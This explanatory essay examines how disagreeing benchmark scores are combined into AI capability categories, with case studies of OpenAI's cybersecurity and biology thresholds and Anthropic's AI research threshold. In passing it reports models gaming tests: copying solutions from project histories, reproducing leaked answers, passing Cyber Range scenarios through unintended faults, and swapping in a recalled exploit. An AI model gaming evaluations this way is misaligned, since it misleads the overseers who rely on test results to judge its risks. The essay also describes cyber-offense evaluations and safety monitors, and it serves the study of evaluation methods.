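# How to set AI capability categories when benchmarks disagree

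## How benchmark scores become a category, and why they disagree

An AI capability scale sorts AI systems into ordered categories by what they can do. AI companies and regulators use such scales to decide how to treat a system. A model in a higher category may need stronger protection against theft, a narrower release, or a notice to a public authority. Much of the evidence for a system's category comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In practice assessors use several benchmarks, and these can place the same system in different categories, so the scale needs a rule for combining the results. The designers of scales for hurricanes, famine and river quality faced the same problem and solved it in different ways.

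### From a score to a category

An *indicator* is a measurement, such as a benchmark score, that helps place a system on the capability scale. A *category* is one step of that scale, often with an action attached, and a *threshold* is the point at which a category begins. A system's *profile* is its full set of results, one for each indicator, before anyone combines them.

A hypothetical scale uses three benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. Category 1 covers scores below 40, category 2 starts at 40, and category 3 starts at 70. If a system scores 95, 75 and 10, either of the first two scores would put it in category 3, but the third would put it in category 1.

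The thresholds on this scale are numbers, but many real ones are descriptions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a threshold for finding security flaws in software could be a number, such as a test score or a count of flaws found from a given list, or a description, such as performance at "high-school level". When the threshold is a description, a score is only a proxy for it. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives an example. Evaluators can't let an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

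So when a threshold is defined in words, somebody has to judge how strongly passing the test indicates the ability. Developers often handle this with a safety buffer, setting the pass mark low enough that a model reaches it some time before it has the ability. A model that passes is then close to the category but may not be in it.

Gekker and colleagues say a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond to a real increase in the threat, and that experts who look at the results should be able to agree whether the model has crossed it. They want people to argue over that last point while designing the threshold, before any results come in. The rule for settling conflicts between benchmarks should also be set before then, because a company that has already seen scores of 95, 75 and 10 can choose the rule that gives it the category it wants.

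### Why benchmarks disagree about one system

Benchmarks sometimes measure different abilities even when their names suggest the same one. *BenchBrowser* (2026) checks for convergent validity, which means that two benchmarks measuring the same skill should rank models in much the same order. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, the number of model pairs that both benchmarks order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Benchmarks with the same label can fail this check, partly because their scoring rules reward different things. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of 11 models on 15 widely used benchmarks, also treats conflicting rankings as one of the main faults of current testing.

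A test can also include tasks that don't measure the skill it is named for. Several evaluations of AI hacking ability have borrowed challenges from CSAW, a long-running, student-friendly security competition, and Gekker and colleagues point out that some of them have little to do with security. One involves finding a path through a maze inside a neural network. A model could do well on such tasks and still be poor at hacking.

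Even within one subject, problems may not fall on a single scale of difficulty. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, described two models' results on FrontierMath, a tiered set of hard mathematics problems. One model solved about 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of the top tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. There may be no answer to which is better at mathematics. When scores disagree for this reason, the profile accurately describes an uneven system, and the measurement is not at fault.

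Benchmarks can also conflict when one is too easy or too hard for the systems under test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on it. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from that level, the paper calls this stagnation. A saturated benchmark puts all strong systems in the top category, while one that is far too hard puts them all in the bottom category.

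GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored very high on one mathematics benchmark and very low on another. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the model 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. It had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and it scored 3%, or about two conjectures. On the invented scale above, the first score puts the model in category 3 and the second in category 1. Both scores may be right, because the two tests leave out nearly all problems whose difficulty lies between that of very hard solved problems and famous unsolved ones.

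Benchmarks also contain errors, which can raise or lower a score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions failed. Others checked for features that the description didn't include.

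That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If they are unsolvable as written (OpenAI's wording is "extremely difficult or impossible"), a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%. No one could then reach a 90% threshold without having seen the answers.

The models had also seen some of the tasks before. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that, for some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and readers can't tell from a score of 80 alone how much each affected it.

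Replacing the benchmark did not help much. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In this benchmark, some of the tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories. Math benchmarks have errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

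Finally, the conditions of the test matter, sometimes more than anything else. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as an equation, which in simplified form is

score = h(ability; protocol, resources, judge) + noise

where *h* belongs to one version of one benchmark. The protocol covers the instructions and tools that the model gets, the resources are the computing effort it may spend, and the judge is whatever marks the answers. Change any of these and the score can move while the model stays the same.

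A model's score on a single benchmark can vary enough with the test setup to change its category. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a striking example from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that shows the model each position and passes back its move. In the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 99.9% in the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With category thresholds at 40% and 70%, these scores would place Astra in all three categories.

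OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a similar change. A widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol took each number from a different harness, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW. TNW had printed the comparison too.

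ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. The second result seems more relevant to a category that triggers safeguards, because someone intent on misuse would pick the better setup.

All this has to come before any rule for combining scores, because a rule treats a low score the same way whatever caused it. The 10 in the invented profile might reflect a real gap in ability, a test that no system can yet do, a set of broken tasks, or a harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

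### Four rules

Some scores will still disagree after the assessors have done what they can about faulty ones. There are four basic ways to turn disagreeing scores into a category, and for the profile of 95, 75 and 10 they produce three different categories.

- Under the *any-one rule*, a system enters a category as soon as one indicator reaches its threshold. The 95 is enough for category 3.
- Under the *majority rule*, enough indicators must reach their thresholds, either by simple count or by weight. Two of the three are above 70, so this is category 3 as well.
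- The *averaging rule* combines the scores into a mean, with or without weights, so that a high score can make up for a low one. The plain mean is 180 ÷ 3 = 60, which is category 2.
- Under the *all-must-pass rule*, every indicator must reach its threshold. The 10 falls short even of 40, and the system stays in category 1.

It is a little odd that the average, which looks like the moderate choice, picks the only category that no benchmark supports.

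The right rule depends first on how the abilities relate to what the category covers. Gekker and colleagues observe that most threats either need several abilities together or can arise along several routes. If a cyberattack requires three skills, a system that lacks one can't complete it, however well it scores on the other two. That supports an all-must-pass rule, which OpenAI applies to the three tests in its cybersecurity threshold. If each skill is a separate route to the same harm, a pass on any one test is enough to put the system in the category.

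Another option is to publish the profile without combining the scores. This loses no information, and a reader can see that the system is strong in two areas and weak in a third. But whether to release the system is a yes-or-no decision, so someone will combine the scores anyway, perhaps without writing down how.

### What an average assumes

The other three rules compare each score with a threshold on its own benchmark. Averaging adds scores from different benchmarks, so those scores must share a unit.

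The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius scale doesn't start at a true zero as the Kelvin scale does. Exam marks are less informative than Celsius temperatures, since they can put people in order but give little indication of how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if one person gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

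Lizka describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag" of tasks, chosen and weighted by its makers. If many of the tasks are of similar difficulty, a small gain in ability around that level will raise the score a lot, while the same gain elsewhere will hardly change it. So ten points on one benchmark have no fixed relation to ten points on another, or even to ten points further up the same one. Lizka makes exceptions for measures with more natural units, such as how long a task takes a human, and admits to having no real background in benchmarking. But the argument rests only on the fact that nobody has shown the units to be equal.

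A small change in scoring can change a system's category. Suppose the third invented benchmark gives credit only for complete solutions. As Gekker and colleagues note, a system that gets 90% of the way through such a task scores zero for it. If the benchmark's makers start giving partial credit and the system's score rises from 10 to 40, its mean rises from 60 to 70 and it moves up to category 3, although its capabilities haven't changed. Under the other rules, the designers of the categories could correct for this by moving the threshold on that one benchmark. With an average, they would have to decide how many points of partial credit equal one point under the old scoring, which raises the question of units again.

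Weighting the benchmarks does not avoid the difficulty, because the weights in an average are exchange rates between scores. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) makes this point about composite indices in general. Where a high score can compensate for a low one, the weights express trade-offs, and leaving them out amounts to making them equal. The invented profile is quite sensitive to the weights, and anyone who prefers a particular category can find weights that produce it. If the third benchmark gets 10% of the weight and the others split the rest evenly, the mean is 77.5, in category 3. With equal weights it is 60, and with 70% on the third benchmark it is 32.5, in category 1.

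### How each rule multiplies errors

Every indicator sometimes misclassifies a system. Suppose each of three benchmarks wrongly passes 10% of the systems that lack the ability being tested. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one benchmark doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

Under the any-one rule, a system without the ability stays out of the category only if all three benchmark results are correct. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule wrongly admits 27.1% of such systems. The all-must-pass rule admits one only if all three results are wrong, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A two-of-three majority rule admits one if at least two results are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, which makes 2.7% in total. Adding the 0.1% chance that all three are wrong gives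 2.8%.

The order reverses for systems that do have the ability. If each benchmark wrongly fails 10% of them, the any-one rule misses a system only when all three benchmarks fail it, which happens 0.1% of the time. The all-must-pass rule misses a system when at least one benchmark fails it, which happens 27.1% of the time. The majority rule's error rate stays at 2.8%.

Doctors have long known about this trade-off. An appendix to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of lie detectors in security screening, describes it for medical tests. Doctors use the any-one arrangement ("parallel" testing) to rule out a disease, since a patient who tests negative on everything very probably does not have it. They use the all-must-pass arrangement ("serial" testing, where each positive result leads to the next test) when they want firm grounds for treatment.

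Adding a benchmark also changes how strict a company's scale is, even if every threshold stays the same. With ten independent indicators instead of three, the any-one rule would wrongly admit 65% of the systems that lack the ability, and the all-must-pass rule would wrongly exclude 65% of those that have it.

The averaging rule has no comparable figure, because its result depends on how large an error is as well as whether one occurs. If leaked answers raise one of three scores from 30 to 95, the mean rises by almost 22 points.

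The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume the benchmarks are independent. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both draw on public software projects, so a model trained on them may have seen answers to both. A harness that discards reasoning could lower the score on every long task it runs. Costa warns that shared tasks and protocols can produce correlated errors, and Lizka guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points.

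If the three benchmarks always err together, every rule has an error rate of 10%, and running three benchmarks is no better than running one. In a hypothetical intermediate case, a common leak causes 5% of the systems that lack the ability to pass all three benchmarks, and independent errors bring each benchmark's total error rate to 10%.

| Rule | Wrongly admits, independent errors | Wrongly excludes, independent errors | Wrongly admits, with the common leak |
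|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All-must-pass | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% |

The any-one rule gets somewhat better because its mistakes now overlap, but the all-must-pass rule gets fifty times worse. It was reliable only because three separate errors were unlikely to happen together, and a single leak can cause all three.

### Which error costs more

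No rule minimizes both kinds of error at once, so the choice of rule depends on how much harm each error does. Gekker and colleagues write that an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict burdens a harmless model and may lose credibility by the time a real danger turns up.

The standard statistical answer, which the National Research Council also gives, is to multiply each error's cost by how often it will occur and choose the rule with the smallest total. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one system in ten has the dangerous ability and that the errors are independent, at 10% in each direction. Let needless safeguards cost 1 unit and a missed ability cost *k* units. The expected cost per system is then

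- any-one: 0.9 × 0.271 + 0.1 × 0.001 × *k*
- two of three: 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 0.028 × *k*
- all-must-pass: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.271 × *k*

The all-must-pass rule causes the least expected damage if *k* is below 1, meaning a missed ability does less damage than needless safeguards. The majority rule is best for *k* between 1 and 81, and the any-one rule is best above 81. If half of all systems had the ability, the any-one rule would be best whenever *k* is above 9. So someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm might still reasonably prefer the majority rule, as long as the ability is rare.

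These figures depend on inputs that are rarely known, as the National Research Council says of its own field. Medical researchers can estimate error rates from hundreds of patients whose diagnosis they later confirm. People who classify the most advanced AI systems have only a handful of cases and usually no independent way to find out which systems had the ability. They are left with a rough judgement about how harmful a mistake would be. If a missed ability could be catastrophic, that judgement can support precautionary classification, which means treating a system as if it were in the higher category because nobody can rule that category out.

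A designer can also trade one error for the other by keeping the any-one rule and raising the thresholds. Reducing wrong admissions from 27.1% to 10% requires that each of three independent benchmarks wrongly pass no more than about 3.5% of systems. The higher thresholds will then miss more of the systems that have the ability.

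## OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold: three tests that must all be passed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts the company's models by how much they could help someone cause severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. In each area, a model can be rated High or, above that, Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs stronger safeguards, during development as well as before release.

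A model must do well on all three cybersecurity benchmarks before OpenAI will consider it High in that area. OpenAI has published results for one model just below this threshold and another just above it.

### From a sentence to three tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released in February, defines High capability as removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can qualify either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice.

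Either route is enough to meet the definition, but OpenAI requires a model to pass all three tests. It looked at past incidents in which attackers did severe harm by one of these routes and found that every incident had required three skills: discovering advanced flaws and ways to exploit them, automating an attack toward a goal, and being consistent enough to work at scale or avoid detection. If both routes need all three skills, a model that lacks any one of them can't take either route.

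I think most people would find this argument convincing, but it relies on past incidents. These show which skills earlier attackers had, and a new kind of attacker might manage without one of them. For example, a model that is cheap to run could perhaps make up for inconsistency by trying repeatedly. OpenAI answers that defenders look for exactly that pattern.

Each skill has its own benchmark.

| Skill | Benchmark | Task | How OpenAI scores it |
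|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Capture-the-flag, professional level | Solve security puzzles by recovering a hidden piece of text | At least one success in 12 tries, from 16 runs |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in isolated copies of web applications | Average success of a single try, over 3 runs |
| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step operation in an emulated network | At least one success in 16 tries |

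OpenAI admits that all three tests are easier or narrower than real cyberattacks. The capture-the-flag puzzles follow scripted paths and test skills in isolation. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI ran just 34 of its 40 tasks because of technical problems. Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and interrupt the model, and its networks contain fewer distractions than real ones.

OpenAI calls excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because a model that passes them all might still fail against a real target. A model that fails any one test does not qualify, since if it can't get through an unguarded practice network, it presumably can't get through a guarded real one.

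The weakness of requiring a model to pass all three tests is that faulty tasks or a poor setup can make a capable model fail one test and miss the threshold.

When a model passes all three tests, OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, look at the results together with other evidence. In February, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. It treated the model as High anyway, because the model had met all the pass marks, which OpenAI called "canary thresholds", and OpenAI could not rule the category out. Passing the three tests was therefore enough for a precautionary classification as High, though it doesn't establish that a model is High.

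Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also serve as early warnings, but reaching one triggers further review and does not by itself put the model in the higher category. Reaching OpenAI's canary thresholds triggered the safeguards themselves.

Those safeguards hinder harmless users. One is a monitor that reads conversations and can block dangerous ones. OpenAI tuned it to catch as much as possible, and on a deliberately hard test set, only 24.1% of the model responses it flagged were in the two risky classes it was looking for. Ordinary traffic is easier, so the usual figure may be much better. If GPT-5.3-Codex did not belong in the High category, the safeguards hindered legitimate security researchers unnecessarily.

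### Two models, seven weeks apart

OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High. The two models scored the same on capture-the-flag. Scores rose from 87% to 90% on CVE-Bench and from 53% to 80% on Cyber Range.

OpenAI's stated reason for placing the first model below the threshold was that it was not consistent enough. In the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks. It made this point about CVE-Bench, where it described the model's performance as strong but below the threshold.

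CVE-Bench barely separates the two models. Each of its 34 tasks was run three times, so a gap of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102, which chance could easily produce. Neither system card states the cut-offs as numbers, but if OpenAI had a fixed one for CVE-Bench, it must have been above 87% and no higher than 90%. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI chose the cut-off before seeing the scores.

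Cyber Range shows a much clearer improvement, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, but OpenAI changed the test between the two releases. In December it had 11 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of them (72.7%). OpenAI added four more for the February release, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, which lowered its score to 53.3%.

On the 11 older scenarios alone, GPT-5.3-Codex passes 10, or 90.9%. That is 18 points better than its predecessor, compared with a 27-point lead on the new set. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a still older model, scored 81.8% in December, more than the 80% GPT-5.3-Codex scored on the harder set in February. If a company had written "75% on Cyber Range" into its rules in December, the same rule would have been considerably stricter by February.

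With only 15 scenarios, each is also worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex passed one of them by a route that the designers did not intend. OpenAI then closed that route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. Without that pass, GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed 7 of 15, or 47%. The February card's table credits GPT-5.2-Codex with the pass, but its text names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only earlier model to have solved the scenario.

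GPT-5.3-Codex found unintended shortcuts too. In one scenario it got past the defenses through a fault in the test environment. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model could no longer win, and OpenAI recorded a failure. That decision is debatable, because real networks also have unintended faults and OpenAI itself called the behavior realistic.

### One success in sixteen tries

Cyber Range counts a scenario as passed even if the model succeeds in only one of 16 attempts, so a score of 80% does not mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time. On CVE-Bench, one success in 16 attempts would score about 6%.

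If each try has a probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to three invented success rates, on the assumption that every task in a benchmark is equally hard.

| Success rate on one try (invented) | Score with CVE-Bench's method | Score with the capture-the-flag method | Score with Cyber Range's method |
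|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten could therefore score about 81% on Cyber Range. The score also depends on the number of tries. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have an expected score of 56% with 16 tries and 81% with 32.

An attacker can often try again, so a test meant to rule out an ability should give the model many chances. But a score counted this way is almost no evidence of consistency, which OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex lacked. Of the three tests, only CVE-Bench measures consistency, and the models were three points apart on it.

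At least the all-must-pass rule never adds these unlike scores together, as an average would.

### A fourth test that no model passed

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and saw much less progress. It used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a long operation and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the scenarios. It often started reasonably well but went off track over several stages, or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

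Irregular also ran shorter tasks in three areas, and OpenAI printed the results beside those of two earlier models.

| Irregular's short tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The plain GPT-5.2 matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three areas, although it scored lowest of the four models on OpenAI's Cyber Range. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was "materially similar" to both its predecessors.

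Some of the disagreement probably comes from the setup. Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's own coding software with web search, but ran the older models in its own harness. The setup can affect scores considerably. In December, with a different setup and only the medium and hard tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks, 11 points more than in the February comparison.

CyScenarioBench may also simply have been too hard to tell the models apart, since GPT-5.2-Codex had completed nothing either.

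Some outside evidence also pointed the other way. OpenAI reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours and find new flaws in real software. This is hard to reconcile with the model failing to stay on track during long tasks, unless finding flaws requires less planning than running an attack.

Irregular described High as a conservative choice that early-warning thresholds can trigger, and did not say that OpenAI had misclassified the model. But its result shows how much an all-must-pass rule depends on the list of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the three tests OpenAI chose, but it would have stayed below High if CyScenarioBench had been a fourth required test. The argument from past incidents doesn't settle which benchmark should represent "attacks from start to finish".

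### Biology, where a failed test does not keep a model out

OpenAI handles biology differently. There, High means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, so it runs four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

Both Codex models beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on questions about virology experiments but fell short of the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, where the model has to find what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. OpenAI still treated both models as High, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series.

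Neither of those cards explains how to combine the four tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer by setting a numerical threshold for each. Because models are trained to refuse dangerous questions, OpenAI calculates a second score that counts each refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
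| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. Under the rule OpenAI used for cybersecurity in February, which required a model to pass every test, failing ProtocolQA would have kept Astra out of the High category.

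One of the three passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly and refused 16. Counting those 16 as correct gives an upper limit of 54, since the model would surely have got some wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model that won't answer, but it makes High easier to reach.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the two areas have different rules. A plausible reason is that the cybersecurity tests measure separate skills that an attacker needs together, while the four biology tests largely overlap because they all measure whether a model knows how laboratory work goes wrong. If a model passes three tests of much the same ability and fails the fourth, the failed test may be the outlier. OpenAI may also prefer to accept a false alarm in biology because missing a real danger could be so harmful.

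One problem with counting passes is that tests can be retired. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. That would leave one pass and one failure.

The thresholds have also changed slightly. The Codex cards compared virology scores with 22.1%, which they called the median expert's result. The Astra card calls the same number the mean and sets the threshold at 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. The ProtocolQA threshold stayed at 54%, but its label changed from a consensus of experts to the 80th percentile. Neither change affected Astra's category, but such changes could affect the category of a model near a threshold.

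### Astra and the Critical category

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was asking whether a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition has a set of tests under it that a model must pass in full.

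OpenAI reached its decision in two steps. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. As a precaution while it gathered more evidence, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that OpenAI now believed the model met the Critical threshold. The GPT-5.3-Codex card in February, by contrast, had left the question open.

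The three tests for High were of little use by this time. OpenAI had retired capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, and Cyber Range is not among the six automated tests it adopted for Astra.

On one of the six, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest level of reasoning effort. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI's launch page presents the perfect score as an achievement, but the system card warns that contamination may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

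OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to OpenAI figures reprinted on the blog of the company noze. The new flaws may be harder, so Astra's drop from 100% on the earlier version may not be due to contamination alone. But if the Critical category had depended on a cut-off of, say, 50% on ExploitBench, the choice of version would have decided whether Astra was rated Critical.

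The other tests also point to different levels. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four tries on one benchmark of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. It succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in an internal test of escaping from restricted software environments. OpenAI gives no rule for combining these results.

Instead, OpenAI added more direct evidence. Its experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they couldn't give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release. On the operating system, it gained unauthorized control in less than 12 hours.

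An assessment like this is much closer to the threshold's wording than a benchmark score is, but it is harder to repeat. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect people who still use the products, and outsiders have to trust its judgement that the targets were properly defended.

Irregular also tested Astra, and its assessment was again more reserved. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model completed 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. It solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind the Critical threshold describes.

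When judging whether a model *can* do something, one verified success outweighs many failures elsewhere, especially when those failures may reflect a different target or a smaller budget. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 assisting copies of itself and work for more than a day. But the first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's experts describe two. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met or how many systems count as "many". Its evidence seems strong that Astra is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, but weaker that Astra meets the threshold as worded.

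### Changes to the framework

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI had already noted that its framework seemed to require safeguards whenever employees used a High cybersecurity model internally. It had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it promised to clarify this in a later version of the framework.

Internal safeguards therefore depend on two abilities together, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for the second. An all-must-pass rule needs a way to handle missing results. If "not shown" counts as "failed", a model is exempt from the requirement because nobody has built a good enough test.

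In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. By August, it was planning to change the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a rewrite of a document that largely dates to 2023, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says more cautiously that the company was looking to "evolve" it.

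OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes procedures that depend less on capability scores. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet these standards.

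## Anthropic's AI research threshold: what decides when the tests are saturated

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI research, because a model that could do this research without people might speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic could no longer assess and reduce the risks in time. Anthropic also sees this ability as an early sign that models could do other kinds of research on their own.

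Anthropic built automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of them, so Anthropic needed another way to decide whether it was below the threshold.

### A threshold defined by a job

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three levels of ability. At the lowest, called the checkpoint, a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. At the next, AI R&D-4, it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. At AI R&D-5, it can dramatically accelerate the development of more capable models.

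AI R&D-4 requires a security standard called ASL-3, which Anthropic had already adopted. It also requires a written case that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level.

Testing whether a model can do a whole job is hard, so Anthropic used smaller research tasks to check whether it could rule out that a model had reached the threshold. An entry-level researcher should be able to do most of these tasks, so a model that can't do them can't do the job. But a model that passes might still not be able to do the job, because the tasks are short and well defined, while a researcher has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. For one group of tasks, Anthropic said only that a score above the cutoff would require closer scrutiny.

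### What Opus 4.6 passed and failed

| Task | Mark | Opus 4.6's result | Human time at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing hard software bugs (checkpoint test) | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 on average | Over 1 hour per bug |
| Speeding up low-level code ("kernels") | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental setup | Between 1 and 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 | 8 hours |
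| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | Not given |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | 4 hours |
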